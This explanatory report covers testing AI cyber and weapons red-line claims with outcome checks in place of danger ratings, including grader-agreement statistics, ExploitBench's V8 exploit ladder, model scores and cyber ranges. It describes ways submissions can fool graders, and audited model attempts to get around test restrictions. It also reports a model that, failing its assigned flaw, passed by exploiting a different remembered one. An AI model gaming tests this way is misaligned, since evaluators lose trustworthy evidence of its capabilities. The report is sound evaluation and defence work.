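# Using verifiable outcomes instead of danger ratings to test AI red-line claims

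## Why graders disagree about danger and what an outcome check replaces

In AI governance, a red line is a stated limit on what an AI system may be able to do, what it may do, or what people may use it for. Crossing it should trigger a response, such as a delayed release or tighter safeguards. Many red lines concern help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons. Someone has to decide whether a system has crossed a red line, and weak evidence makes that decision unreliable.

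Much of the evidence on AI red-line claims consists of danger ratings. A danger rating is a human or model grader's judgment of how harmful an output is, usually on a scale with written criteria. An outcome check instead uses a program, an instrument or a record to confirm whether a specified result occurred, so nobody's opinion of the output affects the score. When a program runs the check, researchers also use the term "executable ground truth".

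### One output, two verdicts

*CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of cybersecurity tasks, illustrates how graders can disagree with a past flaw in PHP, a programming language behind many websites. The flaw let PHP write data outside the memory it should have used. Suppose a user asks a model to demonstrate the flaw, and the model produces a short input that makes PHP crash. One grader calls the output safe because the crash proves that the bug is real, which is what a maintainer needs to know, and gives an attacker no control over the machine. Another grader calls it dangerous because a public exploit (an input or program that turns a software flaw into a security effect such as unauthorized code execution) already uses the same flaw to control a server remotely, and the crash takes an attacker part of the way there. Both graders have the facts right, but they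 disagree about how much help is too much.

An outcome check can test the same material. The testers set up two copies of the server, one with the flaw and one with the repair. They hide a secret string, called a flag, in each copy where only a successful attack should reach it. The model's submission passes if it retrieves the flag from the flawed copy but not from the repaired one. A working exploit passes and the crashing input fails, whoever runs the test. Saebo and colleagues score many of their own tasks this way.

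A test's oracle is the part that decides pass or fail. In the server example, the oracle is a program that compares strings. In biology, a computer can confirm fewer results by itself, so the oracle is often an answer key that experts finalize before the test and then use to score it. The test still depends on the experts' judgment, but they exercise that judgment before anyone has seen the model's answers.

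The test in the server example similarly replaced the question "How dangerous is this output?" with "Did this result occur?" The crashing input failed that test, though nobody had established that it was harmless. Somebody had to decide beforehand that retrieving the flag was the result worth testing for.

### Reliability and validity

A score is reliable if another grader, or the same grader on another day, would give the same one. It is valid if it measures the danger that the claim is about. An outcome check mainly improves reliability.

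An outcome check is more consistent than danger ratings, because graders change even their own ratings over time. *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (2023) examined the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security staff use to rate the severity of software flaws and decide how quickly to fix them. When 59 evaluators rated again after nine months, 68% of them changed a severity rating. In the main sample, 85% of evaluators found the system inconsistent, though 80% still found it useful. A program that replays a saved submission against a fresh copy of the target gives the same result each time, barring technical faults.

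An outcome check can be repeatable without being a valid measure of safety. In *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (2026), researchers gave models warnings from a code-scanning program while they wrote web applications, then attacked the applications with real exploits. For one model, the share of applications that fell to an exploit dropped from 32.1% to 22.2%, but the share that worked at all also dropped, from 65.9% to 48.0%. The most frequent warning led the model to put its server at an address that nothing outside could reach, including the exploits. The lower exploit rate is therefore misleading as a sign of safer code, and anyone who repeated the test would get the same result.

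Expert ratings can lack validity even when the experts agree. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) compared an expert ranking of security risks in language-model applications with a ranking drawn from recorded incidents. Prompt injection, in which hostile text overrides a model's instructions, ranked first among the experts but twelfth in the incident data, with an uncertainty range from fourth to eighteenth. Across the 17 risks that could be compared, the two rankings agreed so weakly that the agreement might be due to chance. This shows that a ranking experts endorse can differ from one based on recorded incidents, but it does not show that the experts were wrong, because incident records are biased toward what people notice and report.

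### Agreement beyond chance

The simplest measure of reliability is raw agreement, the share of outputs to which two graders give the same label. It flatters graders, since two people who label at random will also agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the level of agreement expected by chance, and a negative value means the graders agree less than they would by chance.

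For example, two graders might label the same 100 outputs, both saying "dangerous" on 10 and "safe" on 70. They disagree on the other 20, with each grader calling 10 of them "dangerous". Observed agreement is therefore 0.80, and each grader has labeled 20 outputs "dangerous" and 80 "safe". If they had assigned labels at random at those rates, both would say "dangerous" with probability 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.04 and "safe" with probability 0.80 × 0.80 = 0.64, so chance agreement is 0.68. Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.12 / 0.32 = 0.375, which is only "fair" agreement by a common convention.

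The result depends heavily on how rare the dangerous label is. The table shows the worked example between two variants, all with 100 outputs.

| Both say dangerous | Both say safe | Only one says dangerous | Raw agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40 | 20 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 70 | 20 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.375 |
| 1 | 91 | 8 | 0.92 | 0.905 | 0.16 |

When almost all outputs are safe, two graders can agree nearly all the time just by rating almost everything safe. In the bottom row, they agree on 92% of outputs, but they agree on only one of the nine outputs that either of them called dangerous. Red-line crossings are rare by design, so this row is relevant when a developer reports that its graders "agreed on over 90% of cases".

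The same pattern appears in real data. In *MHSafeEval* (2026), a test of chatbots in the role of counselor, a model grader matched human labels on between 77.9% and 86.8% of dialogues, depending on whose labels it was compared with, but kappa was only between 0.327 and 0.387. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* shows the reverse case. Two software engineering experts, with eight and seven years of experience, labeled 50 AI-written programs as secure or not secure. They agreed on 33, or 66%, and kappa was 0.361. That is close to the kappa of the worked example despite much lower raw agreement, because one expert called 30 programs secure and the other 17, which lowers chance agreement to about 0.47. The experts had different ideas of how much risk "secure" allows, and the same one was stricter in 15 of their 17 disagreements.

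### Three psychiatrists and a shared rubric

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) studied expert disagreement about AI safety in mental health. They asked three certified psychiatrists to rate 360 chatbot answers to invented messages from users in distress. The psychiatrists first spent 90 minutes going through the rubric and comparing practice ratings. They then scored each answer from 1 to 5 on eight factors, including the severity and likelihood of harm, without knowing which model had written it.

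For scores on a scale, the usual statistic is the intraclass correlation (ICC). It is the share of all the variation in the scores that comes from real differences between the rated items:

ICC = variance between items / (variance between items + variance between raters + leftover variance)

Jafari and colleagues used a form of the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) that measures how reliable a single rater's scores are. It falls even when raters differ only in strictness. Values below 0.40 count as poor, and values of 0.75 or above as excellent. The ICCs for the eight factors ranged from 0.087, for how clearly an answer marked the limits of an AI, to 0.295, for active listening. Severity of harm scored 0.186 and likelihood of harm 0.161. Across all ratings the ICC was 0.269, so only about 27% of the variation reflected differences between the answers. Averaging the three psychiatrists'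 scores raised the ICCs, but no factor exceeded 0.556.

Raters disagreed most about some of the gravest risks. The average deviation between raters was 0.598 points for answers that might support suicidal thoughts and 0.566 for self-harm, compared with 0.461 for answers that might punish behavior linked to attention-deficit disorder. According to the abstract, disagreement was highest for suicide and self-harm, but the detailed breakdown shows a slightly higher deviation, 0.602, for answers that might reinforce hallucinations.

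Those deviations also call for some caution about the headline result, since half a point on a five-point scale is not a large gap. An ICC can be low because raters differ a lot or because the items differ little, much as kappa falls when one label dominates, and the 360 answers from four mainstream chatbots may well have been similar. The study also had only three raters, all trained in the United States, and used a new rubric. It does show that professional training, a detailed rubric and a calibration session can together fail to produce scores that a second expert would reproduce.

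### Agreement on cyber and weapons-related outputs

Psychiatry might be a special case, since it has few objective tests. The figures now available from the domains where red lines matter most are mixed.

In cyber, Saebo and colleagues had three security experts, with more than five years of practical experience on average, rate 430 tasks on a four-level scale by how much work would remain to turn a minimal correct answer into real misuse. Level 1 is a demonstration that a bug exists, and level 4 is something that already causes unauthorized effects or would do so after a trivial change. Pairs of experts chose the same level 52.5% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha, another measure that corrects for chance, was 0.615, a little under the 0.67 that Jafari and colleagues treat as the minimum for drawing conclusions. When levels 1 and 2 were grouped as safe and levels 3 and 4 as risky, agreement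 rose to 82.4%. More than one pair of judgments in six still disagreed on whether a task was safe or risky, the distinction that would decide whether a model should help. The experts also rated tasks by imagining a correct answer, whereas actual model responses vary more and may be harder to agree on.

The best evidence that experts can agree about danger comes from ratings of chemical and biological outputs. In *FUSE*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had three specialists score 50 conversations in which an automated adversary pressed a model for hazardous content, and 50 answers for how usable their hazardous content was. The ICC was 0.912 for the conversations and 0.853 for the answers, both excellent by the standard that the psychiatrists failed to meet. Overall agreement was high even though one specialist was consistently stricter, by roughly ten points out of 100 on the conversations.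 The specialists may have agreed more than the psychiatrists partly because outputs that range from flat refusal to detailed help are easier to tell apart than outputs of middling quality. The study's model grader put the outputs in roughly the same order as the specialists did, but scored the conversations 23.8 points higher and the answers 18.4 points higher. Jin and colleagues therefore use it to rank models, not to say how dangerous any of them is.

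Agreement also depends on how factual the question is. In *Recoverability-Controlled Safety Miscalibration in Large Language Models* (2026), the same annotators judged whether a model had refused and also gave each response a graded five-point score. Their pairwise kappas ranged from 0.74 to 0.82 on refusal and from 0.16 to 0.50 on the graded score. Asking whether a model refused is already close to an outcome check, and test designers can favor questions of that kind. In *Code Red!*, Al-Kaswan, Deatc and colleagues (2025) first removed programming requests with both a harmful and a benign use, which are the cases people argue about. They then had annotators record whether a model refused each remaining harmful request, added a warning or simply complied.

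Automated graders also disagree about danger. In *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026), three automated safety graders had pairwise kappas of only 0.47 to 0.66, and one flagged far fewer answers about cyberattacks than the others but more about chemical weapons. A developer that switched graders could therefore report less cyber risk and more chemical risk from an unchanged model.

Developers often publish no agreement figure, and sometimes none exists. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial of whether a new model would help novices plan a biological weapon more than an existing model does. Specialists built a rubric with 14 indicators, and one subject-matter expert applied it to each participant's plan, so there was no second rating to compare. For OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), a model graded long written answers on biological threats, and the company validated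 that grader against a trusted biosecurity expert. Neither arrangement is careless, since qualified experts are scarce, but a reader cannot tell from such a score whether a second expert would have moved it across a threshold.

### Error, indeterminacy and what disagreement is worth

Only some disagreements between graders are mistakes. Graders get tired, skip a line or misread the rubric, and a second look or a larger panel will correct much of that. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes such error from indeterminacy, where more than one rating of the same item is correct. The instructions may be ambiguous, or informed people may hold different and defensible standards. A single grader can also find both "dangerous" and "safe" reasonable, as someone might with the PHP crash.

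Most rating tasks hide that last case because graders normally have to choose one option. If two graders both find the two labels equally defensible and each picks one at random, they will disagree half the time, even though they hold the same opinion and neither has made a mistake. Guerdan and colleagues write this as a chain, O = F(Eθ), where θ is the spread of views that graders would hold after careful thought, E is the distortion from error, F is the distortion from having to pick one option, and O is the set of labels the researcher sees. An agreement statistic is calculated from O alone. They favor letting graders mark every option they find reasonable, or at least adding a "maybe". When they compared five commercial models as graders of toxic language, the model that the usual validation method selected performed 34% worse than the one they selected after allowing for indeterminacy.

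The psychiatrists disagreed most about whether answers marked the limits of an AI, because they applied different standards. The strictest psychiatrist gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 answers, including 163 of the 170 that the most lenient gave a 4. Interviews showed that the strictest gave high marks only to answers that explicitly reminded the user that they came from an AI and not a professional, while the most lenient was satisfied if an answer did not pose as therapy and pointed toward professional help. A simple program could check whether the reminder is there, which would settle the factual part of the dispute but not whether an answer without the reminder is unsafe.

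Jafari and colleagues argue that averaging such scores gives a number that no expert would defend, and that pressing the experts to agree would measure conformity within the group. "There's no blood test for a good response," one of the psychiatrists told them. When the team polled more than 100 psychiatrists at a professional meeting, the answers again split almost evenly, according to Stanford's *Study exposes major flaw in AI mental health safety testing*. The researchers recommend that developers publish reliability figures, record each grader's professional outlook, and send the items that divide experts to closer human review.

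For red lines, this argument is persuasive up to a point. If security experts keep disagreeing about the same kind of output, the limit is probably worded vaguely there, and averaging their ratings would hide that. An outcome check would hide it too, because its designers have to choose one result before the test starts. But someone still has to decide whether a red line has been crossed, and documenting the experts' disagreement doesn't settle that.

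Ratings and outcomes can also be checked against each other. Saebo and colleagues gave two models demonstrations that their experts had placed at different levels, and counted how often the models then built an exploit that passed an automatic check. They also counted successes without the demonstrations. At level 4, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash succeeded on 15 of 27 tasks without the demonstration and 26 with it. At level 3, it went from 14 to 17 of 24. MiMo V2.6 Pro went from 21 to 26 at level 4 and from 11 to 18 at level 3. Neither model succeeded on any of the nine level 1 tasks tested, which needed a purpose-built check. The numbers are small, and the test covered only tasks for which a check was feasible. Still, the outcome check showed that the scale tracked how much help an attacker would get, even though experts chose the same level barely half the time.

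## How a program decides that an attack worked

Saebo and colleagues compared their experts' ratings with automatic checks, which needed no grader. Such checks can look for very different things, such as a secret string, a crash, or proof that the attacker's own code has run on the target. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) combines several of these checks in one benchmark and documents them in enough detail to show where each can go wrong.

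An oracle is sound if only submissions that achieved the result pass, and complete if all such submissions pass. Making an oracle stricter usually makes it more sound but less complete. Both properties also depend on the claim the test is meant to support.

### What each kind of oracle establishes

The simplest oracle is the string comparison from the server example. A match with the hidden flag is evidence that protected data got out. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes 22 challenges of this kind, in which models received the source code of programs such as file parsers and had to recover the flags they protected. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, recovered 10 flags, and its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol recovered one. A string match doesn't show how the model got the flag, so a flag leaked by a badly configured server counts as much as one retrieved with a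 real exploit. The check also misses attacks that never touch the flag, such as shutting the target down.

A flag tests whether an attacker can read something. To test whether an attacker can change something, the testers give the model a new random marker for each run and ask it to write the marker somewhere it has no permission to write, such as a database row or a file on the host (the computer that runs the target). The grader then reads that location. If the marker is there, a change took place during this run, since a marker left over from an earlier run would not match. The check can pass without a successful attack if the testers left some ordinary way to write there, and it misses an attack that only copies data. For web applications, one such check may be enough. Lee and Brumley point out that an attack on a web application usually has a single decisive step, such as extracting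 a database, and either takes that step or does not.

Many tests of hacking ability check for a crash instead. The model submits an input, and the grader feeds it to the target program. The submission passes if the program crashes or if a sanitizer (a tool built into the program that detects misuse of memory) reports an error. For example, SEC-bench accepts a submission only if it triggers a valid sanitizer error. Such an error is good evidence that the input reaches a memory flaw, but weak evidence of an attack, because the input may give an attacker no control, as with the PHP crash.

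Crash checks also miss many real exploits. An attacker who has taken control of a program usually wants it to keep running, and some flaws cause no memory error that a sanitizer would detect. V8, the JavaScript engine in Chrome and Edge, translates frequently used code into machine instructions while a page is running. A flaw in that translation produces wrong instructions, which may run without causing an error. Lee and Brumley found that these flaws rarely crash the engine, so sanitizers and crash comparisons both miss them.

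A submission can also fool a crash check that reads only text. If the grader searches the program's output for the opening words of a sanitizer report, a script can print those words. Checking the exit code is no safer, since a script may be able to return the same code as a crash.

Differential execution removes some of these errors. The grader runs the same input on the vulnerable program and the repaired one, and passes the submission only if they behave differently, for example if only the vulnerable one crashes. An input that exhausts the computer's memory would normally fail this test because it stops both versions. The test can still miss a flaw that silently produces wrong results, because it relies on a visible difference.

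Comparing versions of a program may also fail to show what caused a failure. SEC-bench Pro, a harder successor to SEC-bench, covers 183 flaws in two JavaScript engines and runs each submission on a vulnerable version, a repaired version and the latest version. OpenAI found that the public grader could not accurately establish whether the intended source files had caused the failure, so it added an AI agent that audits each attempt and checks whether repairing those files stops the submission from working. The resulting grades are probably more accurate, but they again depend partly on a model's judgment.

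In a challenge-response check, the exploit must produce an answer that did not exist until the test began. If a model's exploit is meant to read any part of the target's memory, the grader stores a random number at some location, gives the exploit the location, and checks whether the exploit returns the number. To test whether an exploit can write to memory, the grader gives it a value to store and then looks for that value. A pass demonstrates the ability, because an answer memorized from a published account of the flaw would not work. The check misses an exploit that has the ability but does not provide it in the form the grader expects.

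A submission will not pass by guessing the secret. A 64-bit secret has 2⁶⁴, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, possible values, so a single guess succeeds with a probability of about 5.4 × 10⁻²⁰. A program that made a million guesses per second, each against a new secret, would take about 585,000 years on average to get one right. ExploitBench uses 64-bit secrets to test reading anywhere in memory and 32-bit numbers to test reading within a restricted area. A guess at a 32-bit number succeeds about once in 4.3 billion attempts, but the grader requires three correct answers in a row, which makes a lucky pass much less likely. These figures assume that the secret is random and that the model cannot read it somewhere else, and much of the engineering in a grader goes into preventing the model from doing so.

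The most demanding check is for code execution, which means running instructions of the attacker's choice on the target. The grader picks an action that the target never performs by itself and that no ordinary input can cause, and attaches a random value to it. If the grader then finds a trace of that action with the same value, the attacker's instructions ran during the test. The check is narrow, though. An exploit that runs code by some other route leaves no matching trace and fails the check.

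### ExploitBench's ladder of 16 capabilities

ExploitBench consists of 41 flaws in V8 that its developers have already fixed. A model receives the vulnerable source code, a short description of the flaw and the patch that fixed it, but no working example of an attack. The benchmark therefore tests whether a model can exploit a known flaw, not whether it can find one. Lee and Brumley left V8's normal defenses on, including its sandbox, which confines a web page's objects to one region of memory so that a flaw there does not expose everything else. Google offers $10,000 to the first researcher who submits a working exploit for one of these flaws against a deployed version of V8.

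The benchmark divides the path from reading a patch to running code into 16 capabilities in five tiers. The paper numbers the tiers from 5 down to 1, but the table uses names and lists the easiest tier first.

| Tier | Capabilities | What the submission has to do | How the program checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching the code | 2 | Run the function and the lines that the patch changed | A version of V8 that records which lines ran |
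| Triggering the flaw | 3 | Produce a difference from the repaired version, a memory-error report or a crash | Runs on the vulnerable and repaired versions |
| Control inside the sandbox | 4 | Locate and forge objects, and read and write sandboxed memory | Challenge-response with random objects and numbers |
| Access beyond the sandbox | 5 | Reveal where three areas of memory lie, and read and write anywhere in the process | Challenge-response, plus a test of the revealed addresses |
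| Full control | 2 | Redirect execution to a given address, and run the attacker's own code | A random target address and a random name |

One of the two checks in the last row tests whether an exploit can redirect execution. The grader reserves a page of memory at a random address and marks it so that any attempt to run instructions there causes a fault. Code inside the engine catches the fault and gives credit only if execution had arrived at exactly that address. The other check tests code execution. The grader generates a name from eight random bytes, and the attacker's code has to give this name to the engine's main thread, which runs the page's JavaScript. JavaScript has no function for renaming a thread, and V8 never renames that thread itself, so the right name is good evidence that the attacker's code has called the operating system directly. The paper is not entirely consistent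 here, since its implementation section instead describes attacker code that prints a flag.

A model can rebuild and debug its own copy of V8 because the grader runs submissions on separate copies that the model cannot change. No human or model judges the outcome. The model has 300 turns, each with one round of reasoning and one tool use. Lee and Brumley limited turns instead of hours or dollars because a time limit penalizes models with slow servers and a cost limit penalizes expensive ones. Within those turns, a model can submit any number of times, and it keeps any capability it has earned.

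### Why the grader randomizes and isolates

Most of ExploitBench's precautions protect soundness, each by blocking a particular way to pass without the capability. The last row of the table concerns repeatability.

| Precaution | What it prevents |
|---|---|
| New memory layouts and secrets in every round | An exploit that reuses an address from an earlier run or a published account |
| One use of each challenge per round | Trying answers until one is right |
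| A reply that lists only the capabilities earned | Learning about the grader's workings from repeated submissions |
| A separate channel for results | A script that prints the expected answer |
| No functions for reading or writing files | A script that reads the secrets from disk |
| No command for choosing the exit number | An imitation of a crash |
| Checks compiled into the engine | Switching a check off through a setting or a replaced file |
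| A locked record of the target address | An exploit that changes the target to suit itself |
| Reduced privileges and separate user accounts | Another process that sets the thread's name from outside |
| A new working folder for every submission | Files left over from an earlier submission |
| Fixed versions of all supporting software | Different results when someone rebuilds the test later |

The separate channel matters because a submission controls what it prints, so the model could have written any verdict that the grader read from the ordinary output. In ExploitBench, the grader sets up a pipe (a connection between two programs) beforehand, and the checks inside the engine send their verdicts through it. This barrier is imperfect because the checks run inside the program that the exploit is corrupting, so Lee and Brumley also searched the records afterward for submissions that wrote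 to the pipe directly.

Each submission has to demonstrate a capability in all three rounds. This reduces completeness, because an exploit that usually works can still fail the test. If an exploit works 80% of the time and the rounds are independent, it passes with probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512, so it fails almost half the time. Lee and Brumley accept this because they want to credit exploits that work reliably on the version tested.

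The rule is less strict than it sounds because a model can submit more than once. With five submissions, the same exploit has about a 97% chance (1 − 0.488⁵) of passing at least once. An exploit that works only half the time passes one submission in eight, but it has a 93% chance of passing at least once in 20. Credit for a capability therefore proves that the exploit once worked three times in a row, but not that it would probably work on a single attempt, which may be all that a real attacker gets.

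The new layouts in each round caught some submissions that had a fixed memory address written into them. Lee and Brumley ran an automatic audit of 615 runs and found 429 such submissions, none of which received credit. A weaker grader would probably have passed fewer than 429, because some of the addresses were guesses or obvious placeholders. The audit also flagged a few attempts to get around the test's restrictions, and none of these earned credit.

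### How the choice of tier changes the headline

Lee and Brumley tested nine models, running each one three times per flaw. Eight were publicly available, and Anthropic had shared the ninth, Claude Mythos Preview, only with selected partners. For each model and tier, the table shows the number of flaws, out of 41, on which the model demonstrated at least one capability from that tier in any of its three runs. The last column counts code execution alone.

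| Model | Reaching the code | Triggering the flaw | Control inside the sandbox | Access beyond the sandbox | Code execution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 41 | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 |
| GPT-5.5 | 41 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 41 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41 | 21 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| GLM 5.1 | 38 | 13 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
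| Kimi K2.6 | 41 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 40 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All nine models score about the same in the first column, which is close to meaningless because the patch shows them where the flawed code is. A crash-based benchmark would stop at roughly the second column, where Mythos Preview scores 90% and GPT-5.5 scores 66%. That is a clear lead, but it hardly suggests a different class of model. The same two models score 51% and 5% beyond the sandbox, and 44% and zero for code execution.

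The order of the public models changes too. GPT-5.5 triggered the most flaws, but Gemini 3.1 Pro gained control inside the sandbox on more flaws than GPT-5.5 did. Kimi K2.6 triggered more flaws than GLM 5.1 but got no further on any of them.

Whether a model crosses a red line can depend on which tier the developer chooses. In these runs, all nine models, including two whose runs cost less than a dollar on average, would have crossed a line set at triggering a known flaw in V8, but only Mythos Preview would have crossed one set at code execution.

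The top tier includes two different results, redirecting a program's execution and running the attacker's own code. In the main runs, GPT-5.5 redirected execution on one flaw but did not run its own code. That was enough for the top-tier label on the public leaderboard for Lee and Brumley's *Real exploitation is a ladder*, although GPT-5.5 had shown only 15 of the 16 capabilities. The same page explains the label as "full arbitrary code execution", so a reader who saw only the label would think GPT-5.5 had run its own code in that setup. It did achieve code execution on that flaw when it ran in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool.

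The setup also affected other results. In a second set of runs, the test software sent a model reminders when it stalled, stopped early or had used most of its turns. GPT-5.5 then gained control inside the sandbox on 22 flaws instead of 13, while Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 16 to eight, partly because more of its runs ended in technical failures. Mythos Preview got beyond the sandbox on 27 flaws instead of 21 but executed code on 16 instead of 18. Lee and Brumley kept the runs without reminders as the main result because they wanted to measure a model's hacking ability separately from its response to coaching.

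In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Anthropic researchers Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) combined both sets of runs and reported code execution on 21 of the 41 flaws. The numbers 16, 18 and 21 are all correct, but 21 is based on six attempts per flaw instead of three. Counting individual runs instead of flaws would be stricter. In the main runs, Mythos Preview got beyond the sandbox on 21 of 41 flaws (51%), but in only 41 of 123 individual runs (33%).

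The published accounts also disagree about who ran the test. Cheng and colleagues say that Anthropic ran all the Claude models and gave the results and transcripts to the benchmark's creators, who verified them. The paper says that its authors conducted all experiments and that Anthropic was not involved in the measurements. This disagreement would be a serious problem with danger ratings, because a company could influence how its own outputs are graded. It matters less here because anyone with the saved submissions can rerun the grader on them. It still matters for anything that affects what the model submits, such as its settings or interrupted runs.

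One of the flaws shows why an outcome can be more informative than an expert's forecast. Publicly known exploits for it worked only some of the time, but Mythos Preview built one that worked almost every time. Lee and the person who wrote an earlier exploit had privately discussed the same approach and dismissed it as too complex, according to Cheng and colleagues. If asked for a rating in advance, these two experts would probably have underestimated how far a model could get with this flaw.

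### A general helper or a narrow proof

Lee and Brumley could have used a simpler check for code execution, like the one in ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 flaws in V8, the Linux kernel and other programs. ExploitGym places a small helper program on the target and gives the helper permission to read a fresh flag. An exploit that starts the helper obtains the flag.

Lee and Brumley object that this check treats very different achievements as equal. An exploit might start the helper through a debugging-only feature, through a configuration with the sandbox off, or by redirecting one of the program's functions to another that launches the helper. All three would capture the flag, but they would not be equally useful against a browser that people actually use. The renamed thread is a stricter test, because the attacker's code has to reach the operating system from the thread on which a malicious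 web page would run. That distinction is useful in a benchmark that measures how far a model gets.

Lee and Brumley concede that the helper has advantages. It works on almost any target, whereas the renamed thread depends on facts about V8, so another engine would need its own check. It follows the familiar form of hacking competitions, in which contestants capture flags. It is also more complete, because ExploitBench's check fails an exploit that executes code but finishes its work on a different thread or by starting a program already on the computer. They recommend the helper for measuring how many flaws lead to code execution of any kind.

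The helper seems the better choice for a red line about whether a model can take over a system at all, because a developer should worry more about missing a successful attack than about how elegant the attack is. The narrower proof is more convincing for a claim about attacks on ordinary browsers.

A narrow proof of code execution does not show which flaw made it possible. ExploitGym therefore uses a model judge to check whether the exploit used the intended flaw. Lee and Brumley reject model judges as biased and not fully repeatable, and argue that their own checks are "aligned by design" with the capability they measure. Tests of a later model revealed a case that their design did not cover.

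### Later models and a perfect score

In June 2026, the leaderboard listed no models newer than those in the paper. Lee and Brumley gave Mythos Preview 69% with reminders and 68% without, followed by GPT-5.5 in Codex with 41%. These scores average all 16 capabilities, both easy and hard. A model that never achieved code execution but showed the other 15 capabilities on every flaw would score 94%.

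Developers have reported most later results themselves. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists scores of 100% for Astra, 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 70% for Claude Opus 5. CodingFleet's *Claude Fable 5 Complete Review*, a secondhand source, lists 78.0% for Claude Mythos 5 and 40.0% for Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic says the newer Mythos 5.1 substantially outperforms Opus 5 on the benchmark.

These percentages are not all comparable. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, describes the leaderboard's figure as the average share of capabilities that a model shows across its runs. OpenAI pools five attempts at each flaw and gives full credit if any of them achieves code execution. If a model achieves code execution in one of five attempts and shows eight of the 16 capabilities in each of the others, its pooled score is 100%, but its average is 60%, counting the successful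 attempt as all 16 capabilities.

Because code execution is one of the 16 capabilities, Astra's perfect score means that it achieved code execution at least once on each of the 41 flaws. It got this score even at the lowest reasoning effort that OpenAI tested. In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* still counted ExploitBench among the benchmarks with room to separate strong models. Three months later, Astra had reached the maximum, so the benchmark could no longer distinguish it from a stronger model.

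OpenAI warned that the score may be inflated. In one task, Astra received the description and patch for a flaw but failed to build a working exploit for it. It then recalled a different V8 flaw that was also present in the old version under test and used that one to achieve code execution, and the grader gave it full credit. The assigned flaw happened to be the one for which Mythos Preview had built its unusually reliable exploit, so two quite different achievements received the same mark.

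Whether this is a false pass depends on the claim. The result is sound evidence that Astra can take control of an old version of V8, but not that it can turn the assigned flaw into an exploit, because Astra had tried that and failed. Lee and Brumley designed their precautions to guard against memorized addresses and answers, and they acknowledged that models would use techniques learned in training. Fresh secrets do not stop a model from passing by remembering another flaw and building a working exploit for it. Another run on the repaired version might have exposed the substitution, since a patch for the assigned flaw would normally leave the other one open. The server test described earlier includes this kind of comparison.

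To reduce the influence of memory, OpenAI built a version with 20 serious V8 flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. Astra scored 39.0% on it and GPT-5.6 Sol 5.5%, according to OpenAI. Memorization is not the only possible reason for Astra's drop from 100%, because the new version also tests code execution alone, without credit for the lower tiers, and includes official releases of Chrome. Some of its flaws may not allow code execution, so the highest possible score is unknown.

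Sol's result also affects how to interpret a failure. Lee and Brumley had argued that the public models in their study stalled because of limited reasoning rather than a lack of turns, since the failed runs did not cluster at the 300-turn limit. But OpenAI attributes Sol's 5.5% on the newer flaws to that limit, and reports 11.5% at similar settings when the model ran into fewer limits.

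## Scoring whole attacks: networks, real systems and stolen funds

Even a perfect score on ExploitBench shows only that a model can take control of one program. An intruder who wants a company's research files usually has to find a way into the network, collect passwords and move from machine to machine until they reach the one that holds the files. Some of those steps need an exploit, while others need only a stolen password. If a red line concerns attacks on companies, a completed attack is evidence about the whole sequence rather than the single step that a working exploit covers.

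An exploit that works in a test may also achieve little in practice. *FrontierCyber*, the security company Irregular's account of its new benchmark, explains that the flawed code may not run in the configuration people use, or that an attacker's input may never reach it.

The length of an attack also matters, because small failure rates compound. If an attack has 32 steps and a model has an independent 0.95 probability of completing each one, its probability of completing the whole attack is 0.95³², or about 0.19. At 0.99 per step, it is about 0.72. These numbers are not predictions, since a real agent can retry a step, but they show why success on short tasks is weak evidence of success on long ones.

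The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found such a gap in April 2026. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, AISI reports that the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks that each test a single skill, but completed a simulated attack on a company network in only three of 10 attempts.

### A marker on every host

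Testers run such attacks in cyber ranges, which are simulated networks of computers and services that contain weaknesses. Ghanem (2025) explained in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* that the institute started building its own ranges because public capture-the-flag challenges were unrealistic, were too simple and represented defensive monitoring poorly.

AISI does not publish its ranges for others to run. *AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) provides an open alternative in two parts, one of which contains 110 flaws in 15 real web applications. To pass, an exploit must first produce a specified effect, such as returning a random string from a protected database table. The grader then checks that the web address in the submission matches that of the listed flaw, so an agent gets no credit for exploiting a different flaw of the same type.

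The other part has eight ranges with 156 internal hosts. Only 43 of those hosts lie on an intended attack route, and the rest are decoys or supporting services. An agent starts with the addresses of a few entry points and has to take over as many hosts as it can, writing a marker file on each one. A marker in a folder open to every user counts as user-level control, and one in a folder reserved for the administrator account counts as full control. The grader periodically checks the hosts for these files to record how far the agent got and with what privileges.

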